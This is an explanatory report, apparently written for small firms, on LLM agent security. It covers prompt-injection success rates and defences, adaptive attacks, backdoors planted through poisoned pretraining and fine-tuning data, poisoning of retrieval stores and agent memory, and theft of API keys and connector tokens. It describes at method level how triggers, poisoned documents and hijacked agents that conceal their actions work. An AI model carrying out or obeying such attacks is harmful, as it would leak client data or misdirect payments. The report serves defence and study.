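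The best of these results need some discounting. The attacks in Astra's test came from competitions held in the first months of 2026, so the test measures how well Astra resists tricks that people found before its release. OpenAI's internal test had an even better result, a 0.21% success rate for indirect injection, but the attacker was GPT-Red, an automated system that OpenAI also uses to train its models. A model should do well against the kind of attacker it trained with. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The indirect figure is more relevant to the practice, since most of what its agent reads comes from outside.

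Anthropic also reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. When something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent would meet in use, the attack success rate could therefore be as high as about 2.3%, which would still be a very good result.

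### What repetition does to a low rate

An attacker can usually try again, because emails cost almost nothing to send. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.5%, the lowest rate in the competition, an attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, about 63% in 200, and over 99% in 1,000. To keep that chance below 5% over 200 attempts, a firm would need a model that fails less than once in about 3,900 attempts.

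The data on Opus 4.5 contradict the formula's assumption that attempts are independent. At a 4.7% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts a 38% chance of success within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others hardly break at all, so repeated attempts at the hard ones mostly fail.

Suppose that in half of all deployments 10% of injection attempts succeed, and in the other half none do. The average success rate is 5%, for which the formula predicts near-certain success within 100 attempts. But the attacker would get into almost every deployment in the weak half and none in the other, so the actual chance of success is about 50%. A firm that applies the formula to a published average may therefore overestimate its risk, but it cannot easily tell which half it is in.

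The formula can also give too low a number, because attackers who read the agent's replies can drop what failed and build on what nearly worked, making later attempts more likely to succeed. In the competition, the share of successful attempts stayed roughly constant for most models. For several, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, successes came faster for a while, possibly because participants had found a strategy that worked and kept using it.

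The average number of successes in *n* attempts is still *n* × *p* even if the attempts influence each other, provided *p* is the true average success rate. For 200 attempts at 0.5%, that is one success. But if a fraudster sends the same invoice to 200 firms with identical agents, it will probably either fail at nearly all of them or work at a large share of them.

### Defences that leave the decision to a model

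Many defences try to make the model, or a second model beside it, better at spotting injected instructions. In the most basic defence, developers attack the model during training and reward it for sticking to the user's task. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated version, in which an attacker model learns to find successful injections for the next round of training.

A model trained on known attacks may learn to resist particular tricks without learning to resist injection in general. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers in Canada, China and Sweden ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with attacks that neither had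 seen. The copy trained on the larger collection failed in up to 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in up to 11. The test was small and used tasks already known to be weak, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of four set-ups. They think the larger collection consisted mostly of a few tricks in thousands of wordings. A provider's claim that it trained against many thousands of attacks is therefore weak evidence of resistance without some measure of how much those attacks differed.

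A firm or its software supplier can also change the text around the model, without any training:

- *Marking* puts labels around outside text, so that the model can see where an email or a file begins and ends. Microsoft's version is called *spotlighting*.
- *Instructional hardening* adds explicit warnings to the system prompt, telling the model not to follow instructions it finds in documents or tool results.
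- *Repeating* states the user's request again after each piece of outside text, so that an injected instruction is not the last thing the model reads.
- *Paraphrasing* rewrites outside text before the model sees it, in the hope that an attack depends on its exact wording.

A *classifier* is a separate model that screens incoming text and flags or removes anything that looks like an injection. A general-purpose language model can also do this job, and is then called a "judge".

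Three research groups tested these defences in 2026 and got conflicting results. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on five models, using tasks on which attacks had worked unusually well. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested them on DeepSeek V4 Flash using AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small open models on only AgentDojo's banking tasks. The table shows the attack success rate with each defence switched on. It uses one of the nine models, Qwen-3-14B, to represent the banking tests.

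| Defence | Five models, computing tasks | DeepSeek V4 Flash, AgentDojo | Qwen-3-14B, banking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 47.8% | 81.9% |
| Marking | 25.7% | 18.8% | 88.7% |
| Instructional hardening | 14.3% | not tested | 86.3% |
| Repeating | not tested | 14.9% | 83.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9% | not tested | 86.8% |
| Classifier or judge | 43.8% and 44.0% | 4.1% | 83.9% |
| Restricting tools | not tested | 0.4% | not tested |

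On Qwen-3-14B, every defence that Zhu and colleagues tried made the agent slightly easier to hijack. They suggest that the additional text distracts the model. The one-point rise with repeating could be chance in 576 test runs, but the seven-point rise with marking is less likely to be. The result is limited because the models tested were small and attackers could hijack several of them nearly every time without any defence. That left little room for a defence to make things worse and apparently little prospect of it helping.

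Nguyen and colleagues also found that a defence can backfire. Paraphrasing lowered the average injection success rate but raised it for two of their five models. Adding another defence could therefore make a firm more vulnerable, and a defence that helped one model may need fresh testing when the provider replaces that model.

The effect of defences on useful work also varies between models. Instructional hardening, the best defence in INFUSE, raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rate by 42 percentage points, presumably because attacks no longer diverted it, but lowered Gemma 3 12B's rate by 17 points.

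Results vary most for classifiers, and the type of classifier probably explains much of the difference. The detector in the DeepSeek test was built to recognise injections. The two in INFUSE, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, were built to catch unsafe content in chats, which an instruction in a configuration file doesn't resemble. But a detector built for injections can also stop an agent from doing its work. Help Net Security reports that one of them, PromptGuard, blocked slightly more attacks than a specially trained agent did, but the agent it protected finished only 16% of its users' tasks because PromptGuard discarded every document it flagged, including information the agent needed. Careful wording can also get past such a detector, as it did in EchoLeak.

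A more elaborate approach is to test what caused an action. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pauses the agent whenever a tool returns outside text, then reruns the agent's next step with any instructions removed from that text, without letting anything take effect. If an agent that was about to send an email still plans to send it in the rerun, the user's request probably explains the email. If not, the outside text was probably behind it, and the agent continues with the cleaned version. In tests on AgentDojo with three models, no attack succeeded, and agents under attack still completed 76% of their tasks. The method interfered with 2% to 5% of harmless tasks, and the reruns take time and money. It also removes only instructions, so it would not remove a false account number from a supplier's invoice.

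Zhu and colleagues tested another method, which reads the model's internal state for signs of hijacking. On Qwen-3-14B, it caught 97% of hijackings and raised a false alarm in 5% of normal cases. They trained and tested it on the same kinds of attack, so these figures overstate how well it would work on other kinds. Only the provider could use it on a rented model, because it needs access to the model's internal state.

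### When the attacker knows the defence

Most defences look good in the paper that introduces them, where their developers usually test them against a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can instead study the defence and design or adjust an attack to get around it (an *adaptive attack*).

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one and using both automated search and human testers. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of the 12. The defences included special prompts, training and classifiers, so the problem was not limited to one approach. A near-zero success rate for old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop a new one.

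IterInject describes an attack program that automates much of this work. The program plants an injection and classifies the agent's response as success, partial success, detected or ignored. A language model then rewrites the injection based on that result and all earlier attempts. In one set of tests, this raised the success rate against DeepSeek V4 Flash from 3% with standard attacks to 90%. The gain against GLM-5.1 on AgentDojo was much smaller, from 11.6% to 17.5%.

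The IterInject results with defences on may still overstate how well the defences work. Chen and colleagues present them as evidence that their refined injections carry over to defended agents. An attacker who refined an injection against marking or repeating might well do better than 18.8% or 14.9%.

Some evidence suggests that training can help against adaptive attackers too. PIPETTE, the system built in the training experiment, rewards its attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the same 40 weak spots. The gap between static and adaptive testing is large, but 10% is a low rate for tasks chosen because they were easy to break.

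### Human approval

Anyone who approves an agent's actions needs to be able to see when something is wrong. The competition's concealment rule was meant to test whether users could. In thousands of successful attacks, the agent's final reply looked normal, and Dziemian and colleagues doubt that users could find the problem in the logs. Approval works better before the action than after it, and when the screen shows the exact recipient and content rather than the agent's description of them.

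The value of requiring approval also depends on whether the model decides when to ask for it. OpenAI gives Astra a policy on when it must stop for the user's approval, such as before some purchases and messages. In tests with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the same kind of policy cut unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. But these tests mostly covered agents' own errors. In an attack, an injection that gets the model to send an email may also get it to skip the approval request. The model can't skip this step if the mail software holds every outgoing message until someone releases it.

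### Limits that don't depend on the model

In the IterInject test, restricting tools reduced the success rate of injections to 0.4%. With this defence, the model chooses the tools that the user's task needs before it reads any outside text, and the software removes the rest. If the task is to summarise a document, an injection that asks for a payment fails because the payment tool is no longer available. All three attack methods that Chen and colleagues compared had the same 0.4% success rate, so more refined wording did not help the attacker.

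Tool filtering does not protect against attacks that use only tools the task needs. The payroll theft at the practice, for example, needs only file search and email, which the agent also uses to answer clients. The competition's designers chose harmful actions close to the agent's task, so tool filtering would probably have stopped fewer attacks there than it did on AgentDojo. A tighter restriction would help more, such as a search tool that opens only the files of the client who wrote in.

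CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), goes further by separating planning from untrusted data. It works in four steps:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program. It never sees an email, a file or a web page.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and pulls out the values that the plan needs, such as an invoice number. It has no tools.
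3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks that record against rules written in advance. A rule might say that text from one client's file may go only to that client.

The hidden lines in the fraudster's PDF could still fool the second model, but that model can only return a wrong value. It cannot add a search for payroll details to the existing plan. If the wrong value is an outside email address, the rules can block the message. Microsoft's FIDES system, mentioned in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, takes a related approach. It controls how information may flow through an agent and is meant to prevent indirect injection with certainty rather than with high probability.

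CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. The loss is modest on that benchmark but larger for some kinds of work. A user who asks an agent to "do whatever this email asks" wants the plan to depend on the email, and CaMeL doesn't allow that. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the rules are too strict, the system keeps asking the user for permission, and the user may start clicking "yes" without reading.

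CaMeL's guarantee also depends on an honest user starting the task, but at the accountancy practice the request is itself an email from outside. The IT consultant could get round this by writing fixed plans for common requests. For "has this invoice been paid?", the plan might search the files of the client whose address is on record, look up the ledger and reply only to that address. The hidden lines could then affect only the wording of the answer. Staff would handle requests that fit none of the plans.

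Such limits hold regardless of how capable the model is or how many times the attacker tries, as long as the software enforcing them works correctly. They restrict what the agent may do and where data may go, but they can't verify that the data is true. An injection can still make a summary leave out an overdue tax bill. If the plan is to copy the account number from a supplier's invoice into a draft payment, and the invoice is fake, CaMeL will copy the fraudster's number unless a rule requires it to match the payee details already on record.

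## How does data poisoning reach a firm that trains no model?

Data poisoning can plant instructions, such as hidden lines in a fraudster's PDF, or false content, such as the account number in a fake invoice. A model that never follows planted instructions may still repeat false content.

The accountancy practice trains no model, but corrupt material can still reach its agent from five sources. Two of them, downloaded weights and fine-tuning data, matter only if the practice or its software supplier uses them.

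| Entry point | Who can plant material there | How long it lasts | Could the practice notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's training data | Anyone who publishes text on the web | Until the provider replaces the model, or longer if the next one trains on the same pages | Almost certainly not |
| Downloaded model weights | Whoever trained, altered or republished the model | As long as anyone runs that copy | Only if the bad behaviour appears and is conspicuous |
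| Fine-tuning data | Staff, contractors and anyone whose text becomes a training example | Until someone retrains from clean examples | Possibly, by reading the examples |
| Retrieval store | Insiders and anyone whose documents the practice saves | Until someone deletes the document | Yes, if someone checks the right file |
| Agent's memory | Anyone whose text the agent reads or whose link a user clicks | Until someone deletes the entry | Yes, if the product shows its saved entries |

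### The provider's training data

Providers train LLMs on text from a vast number of public web pages, so anyone who can publish online has some chance of getting text into a model's training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and gave larger models proportionally more text.

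The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The team intended these documents to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They then gave each model 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable its continuations were.

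Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their percentage of the training text. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents were enough even for the largest model, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up 0.00016% of its training text.

Gibberish is easy to measure but does little harm to a firm beyond making the model briefly useless. The team also tested the models straight after *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, before the training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related test, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German weakened as clean training continued. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

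A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then turned them into agents using only clean data. The poisoned documents resembled changelogs, forum answers and similar technical writing, and stated as fact that a certain kind of file path calls for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without touching the model again.

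The trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, so the victim's own request would contain it. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored as well as clean models on ordinary tests. A firm that tried out such an agent on its normal work would see nothing wrong unless that work included the trigger.

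This attack required far more than 250 documents. By the paper's figures, 0.1% was about 500,000 short documents. With 2,500 documents, which held about as much text as the 250 longer ones in the earlier study, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests. That result comes from a single training run that used a weaker trigger, a rare string that the attacker must plant where the agent will read it. Even so, 250 is not a good estimate of how many documents a harmful backdoor would need.

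An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through website comments. They simulated the process on stored copies of web pages, without posting anything online:

1. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
2. When software extracted the text from those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived.
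3. Filters for language and quality kept 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need roughly 190,000 attempts to place 250 comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300, assuming that the sites accept the comments and that a crawler later collects the pages. But these comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might have much less effect than 250 of those documents. Advertisements did not work, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers collect.

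False content may survive a provider's processing better than crude backdoors do. Some providers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish-type poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

They also trained models on comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The bias therefore faded more in the larger model, whereas the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study grew stronger with model size. The two studies planted different behaviours, and all their models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the practice can't safely assume that either trend holds for the model it rents.

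### Downloaded weights and fine-tuning data

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so that others can download and run it. A ten-person practice is unlikely to run such a model itself, but the company that sells it accounting software might. Whoever trained or altered the weights may have planted a backdoor, which is much easier than getting comments past a provider's filters. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a backdoor can survive later safety training.

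A checksum or digital signature can show that a downloaded file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher's training was clean. The practice can at least ask its supplier which model the product uses, where the supplier got it and whether anyone has modified it.

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a firm's past replies to clients. Here too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to comply with harmful requests that contained an ordinary-sounding phrase. The attack succeeded over 90% of the time after about 90 examples, or 2% of those that taught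 the model to refuse, were poisoned.

Clean training afterwards reduced that rate to almost zero. This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' study, in which a backdoor survived clean training. A likely explanation is that Sanderson and colleagues' later training taught the model to refuse harmful requests, the direct opposite of what the backdoor did. But the cleaning was incomplete. The backdoor came back when the researchers slightly poisoned the later stage as well, even in set-ups where poisoning either stage alone didn't work.

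A firm usually fine-tunes a finished model as the last step, so no training on clean data follows. But the firm can read its own examples, unlike a provider's training data. If the examples come from client email, someone should read them before training, because outsiders wrote part of them.

### How a planted passage reaches an answer

The retrieval store is an easier target than the model because an attacker doesn't need to influence training. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the modern form of the attack. The attack's name comes from *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the technical term for having a model answer from a retrieval store.

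A planted passage must first rank high enough for the software to fetch it. The search software converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If **q** is the list for the question and **p** the list for a passage, a common similarity score is

score = (**q** · **p**) / (|**q**| |**p**|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for their magnitudes. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The software fetches the few passages with the highest scores, often five. The formula does not account for who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

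The passage must rank high enough to enter the context window and then steer the model's answer. These aims can conflict, since a passage that merely repeats the question would rank very high but contain nothing to change the answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one resembling the expected question and one making the false answer seem right. They planted five such passages per question in a store of nearly 2.7 million texts and got the answer they wanted for 97% of the questions in one dataset, without being able to see the store or query the model.

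They did need to know the question, which limits the attack in general but hardly at all at an accountancy practice, where a fraudster can safely guess that someone will ask which account to pay a supplier's invoice into. The fraudster may also need fewer than five passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that manipulated answers effectively with only one planted text per question.

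### Defences for a retrieval store

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested several defences on 200 questions from two standard datasets. They planted either one passage or five per question, and the model answered from the five top-ranked passages. One type of detector, which looks for unusual patterns in the similarity scores, caught 59 of 60 false answers with one planted passage but none with five. A detector that looks for a passage out of line with the rest presumably has no genuine passage to use for comparison when the attacker has written all five.

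A defence can also cause new errors. The researchers used a second model to judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim or only mentioned it. The table shows the share of answers that endorsed the claim when one passage had been planted.

| Defence | HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | Natural Questions (ordinary web searches) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 42% |
| Instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence | 61% | 55% |
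| TrustRAG (filters passages and resolves conflicts between them) | 11% | 7% |

Telling the model to be careful made matters worse, so such a warning in a firm's system prompt may do harm. TrustRAG did much better, but in a hand-checked set of HotpotQA answers it prevented 16 false answers and introduced six new ones. An attack success rate that counts only the prevented cases would leave out those six.

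*RAGuard* (2026) reports no successful attacks against its two-layer defence, but warns that this is "not a guarantee". It tested only certain kinds of planted text, and coordinated attacks with several passages remain an open problem. Keyword search also resisted nearly all of the planted texts, even with no defence. Those texts were genuine passages rewritten to keep most of their original words, so they had no advantage in a keyword ranking. A passage that copies the question's wording might well rank higher.

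### What companies plant in assistants' memory

Companies are already trying to poison AI assistants' memory, for marketing rather than theft. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant recommendations. All 31 were real businesses, including one that sold security products, and they covered more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services.

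The usual method is a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source in later conversations. Website owners can add the button with free, ready-made software.

Microsoft's findings are good evidence that companies are making these attempts, but not that the attempts succeed. Microsoft does not report how many attempts altered an assistant's memory or changed a purchase. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported tricks no longer worked on its own Copilot. For the accountancy practice, a successful attempt might bias the assistant's answer when a partner asks which payroll software to buy.

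An attacker may not need a click if the agent writes its own notes. Chu describes an attack called MINJA, which used only ordinary queries to plant entries in an agent's memory and succeeded 98.2% of the time. That figure measures how often an entry got in, and is only weak evidence of how often it later caused harm. It should still concern the practice, whose agent takes notes from mail that anyone can send. Chu found no benchmark, up to April 2026, for attacks that persist across sessions, so buyers have no standard score for comparing how well products protect their memory.

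### A false supplier record at the practice

Suppose one of the practice's clients buys wood from a supplier called Harlow Timber. A fraudster emails the practice a notice saying that Harlow has changed banks and that a new account replaces all earlier details. The notice contains no hidden text and no instructions to an AI system. The agent saves it in the client's folder.

In June a member of staff asks the agent which account the client should use for Harlow's latest invoice. The software scores every passage in the client files and fetches the top three. The scores here are invented for illustration:

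| Passage | Written by | Score | Fetched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of new bank details | Fraudster | 0.91 | Yes |
| April invoice with the real account | Harlow Timber | 0.78 | Yes |
| Email about a late delivery | Client | 0.71 | Yes |
| Original contract with the real account | Harlow Timber | 0.66 | No |

The context window now holds two account numbers, one of them listed in a notice as the replacement for the other. The agent recommends the new account, explains that Harlow changed banks and cites the notice in the client's own folder. A careful human assistant might reasonably reach the same conclusion from these documents. The citation may make the advice more persuasive.

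The agent also writes a note in its memory that Harlow has changed banks. If someone later discovers the fraud and deletes the notice, the note can still lead the agent to give the same bad advice.

### What the practice can check

**Provenance checks** record who supplied each document, when and by what route. If the agent had reported that the new account came from an unverified email, the member of staff would have had a reason to call Harlow on a number already on file. Provenance checks alone would not expose a false notice that a criminal sent from Harlow's hacked mailbox. For payment details, the practice needs a stricter rule. The agent may quote only the payee record in the accounting package, and a person may change that record only after confirming the new details by phone.

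**Write permissions** control what can get into the store. At present the agent saves attachments into folders that it later searches. If it saved them to a separate incoming folder that it didn't search, the fraudster's notice could not have influenced the June answer. This is probably the most useful change the practice could make to the store, because it protects against both false content and planted instructions. The drawback is that staff would have to move documents across, and the agent couldn't use a genuine new invoice until they did.

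A quick review of documents before they enter the store would catch some planted material, but a plausible bank notice looks fine to a busy reader. Hidden white text is invisible on the page, so the reviewer also needs to see the text that the software extracts. Reviewing everything may be unrealistic even for a small practice, which could instead concentrate on documents that change bank details, addresses or contact numbers.

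*Rollback* means restoring the store to an earlier, clean state. It requires dated copies of the files and the agent's memory, and a record of which documents the agent used for each answer. Without that record, staff may remove the false notice but miss the memory note and any draft payments based on it. Rollback can't recover money that has already been paid.

None of these checks covers the provider's training data. The practice cannot see which pages the provider used or what its filters removed, so it cannot test the provider's assurances. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must commit to their documents before defenders inspect the data and the finished model. Only the provider has this advantage, since a deploying firm can inspect neither the data nor the model. Switching providers after a suspected backdoor may not help, because both providers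 may have trained on the same web pages.

Hu and colleagues consider controlling an agent's actions the more practical defence, because nobody can guarantee clean training data. Their backdoor does damage only if the agent can run the attacker's command. The practice's agent has no command line, so that backdoor would do no damage there. A backdoor designed to misuse email could still make the agent send out client files.

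## What can an attacker do with access to a firm's AI accounts, keys and connections?

Prompt injection and data poisoning both work through the model. An attacker who has the accountancy practice's API key, or the credentials that its agent uses to open the mailbox, can often bypass the model altogether. How well the model resists injection then makes no difference. Such access can give an attacker four things:

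- **Use of the model.** A thief with the practice's API key can run the provider's model at the practice's expense.
- **Data passing through the model.** An employee's chat login opens past conversations, and a connector's credentials open the mailbox or the client files.
- **Control over the model's behaviour.** Someone who can edit the system prompt, the retrieval store or a tool can change what the agent does for every client.
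- **A copy of the model.** Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it.

A single theft can give an attacker more than one kind of access. A stolen API key mainly lets the attacker use the model, but some providers also store customers' files under the same account, and a key with broad permissions may give access to those too.

### Stolen keys and "LLMjacking"

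A provider accepts requests from anyone who has a working key and bills the account the key belongs to. A key can leak when a developer publishes code that contains it, malware reads it from a settings file, or an employee pastes it into a support ticket. The six national agencies led by ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations protect them poorly, share them between agents or never change them. Sharing also makes a theft harder to clean up, because cancelling a shared key stops every agent that uses it.

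In *LLMjacking*, criminals use or resell other people's access to AI models. Pillar Security compares this to cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The company claims to be the first to publicly document a systematic campaign that ran from finding exposed AI systems to selling access to them.

According to Sysdig, another security company, the criminals use Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected machines, to find model servers that don't require a login. They test what each server can do, then sell access through Telegram and Discord for PayPal or cryptocurrency payments. Sysdig warns that the buyers may want more from the victim than cheap computing. Both companies sell protection against such attacks. Their accounts are good evidence that a market exists, but they don't show how many firms lose money to it.

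The practice rents its model, so it has no model server to leave exposed. But its software supplier may run a relay that adds the practice's key to each request. If that relay doesn't require a login, anyone who finds it can send requests billed to the practice without seeing the key.

Providers usually charge by the token. Suppose that output costs $20 per million tokens and a thief generates one billion:

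(1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000) × $20 = $20,000

The text the thief sends to the model would cost extra. If the theft lasts 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning, the thief would generate about 4,600 tokens per second. One person could hardly use that much, but a reseller's customers might, if the provider's rate limits allow it.

A *spending cap* limits the bill. With a cap of $500 a month, the provider would cut off the thief after at most 25 million output tokens, but it would also cut off the practice's own agent, possibly just before a tax deadline. If each use had its own key and cap, one stolen key wouldn't stop them all.

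An *alert* only notifies someone of the spending. In the weekend example, the thief spends about $333 an hour, so an alert set at $100 would go out after about 18 minutes. If a partner reads it and cancels the key within the hour, the practice loses a few hundred dollars, but an alert that nobody reads until Monday saves nothing. The practice should check whether it has an alert or a cap, because a setting labelled "budget" or "limit" may only send an email. Even a real cap may act late if the provider's usage figures lag. Who ends up paying depends on the contract and the provider's goodwill.

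### How a connector's token opens a mailbox

When the practice first connects its agent to the mailbox, a partner logs in to the mail service and approves the connection. The mail service then gives the agent's software an *access token*, a secret string that the software presents with each request. Many services use the OAuth standard for this. Access tokens often expire within hours, so the software may also receive a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for new access tokens.

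The benefit of this arrangement is that the software never needs the partner's password. But anyone who copies the tokens can read the mail without the password or the login code sent to the partner's phone, because their requests appear to come from software the partner has already approved.

In August 2025 thieves used stolen tokens against customers of Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft. Many firms had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Salesloft said, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, that the attackers had access to its account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens for customers' connections. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how they got into the GitHub account.

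Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, describe what Google's investigators then saw:

1. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves used Drift's tokens to export large amounts of data from many firms' Salesforce systems.
2. On 9 August they used tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.
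3. They searched the exported Salesforce data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. The investigators believe that collecting these credentials was the main aim.
4. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens.

A password in a customer support case could therefore have let the thieves into an unrelated system. Cancelling Drift's tokens would not have prevented this, so Google advised victims to search their own records for exposed secrets and replace them.

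Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though the number of confirmed thefts may be lower. Early statements about the scope proved unreliable. On 26 August Google passed on Salesloft's assurance that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but two days later it told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

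Hundreds of firms had given one supplier standing access to their records, and the supplier kept the access tokens together. The thieves exploited this without having to trick Drift's AI model. Strong passwords and careful staff did little to reduce a customer's exposure.

The customers' own choices did limit the email theft, because the thieves could read only the Workspace accounts that a customer had specifically connected to Drift. An agent's *blast radius* is everything that an attacker could read, change or send by misleading the agent or taking it over. The blast radius of the accountancy practice's agent is much smaller if the practice connects the one shared mailbox than if it connects every partner's mail. With the present connections, a thief who took the tokens from the practice's software supplier could still read all clients' files and alter draft payments. The partner's approval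 at the bank would be the remaining safeguard.

### Exposed tool servers and corrupted packages

Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An *MCP server* is a program that provides an agent with tools, such as one for searching the firm's database, and it often holds the credentials those tools need. If the server accepts requests from the internet without a login, an attacker can use the tools directly.

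The campaign that Pillar Security documented targeted exposed MCP servers as well as models. Sysdig warns that an attacker who takes over an MCP server could move on to file systems and databases. An exposed MCP server may therefore do a firm much more damage than a stolen model key, since a spending cap can limit the losses from the key.

A tool can also be malicious from the start. ASD's ACSC describes attackers publishing tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones. Models choose tools partly by their written descriptions, and they choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Once a firm connects a malicious tool, the tool can send instructions back to the model, making it a permanent source of prompt injection.

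Software developers build most products from *packages*, pieces of code that others publish, and a corrupted package can steal keys from every machine that installs it. LiteLLM is a package that lets one program call many providers' models. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two corrupted versions of it to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, along with *environment variables*, settings in which developers often keep API keys. It sent what it collected to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) explained that with one of the two versions, installing the package was enough to trigger the theft.

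LiteLLM believes the attack started with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software. LiteLLM was still investigating when it published this explanation.

LiteLLM said the corrupted versions were available for about 40 minutes, though Willison put it at a few hours. LiteLLM warned anyone who had installed the package within a window of more than five hours. Even 40 minutes can be long enough to do harm, because many systems automatically install the newest version of a package. Customers were safe if they had *pinned* LiteLLM to an earlier version, meaning that they had set their systems to install only that version. LiteLLM confirmed that the packages were malicious but did not say how many victims there were.

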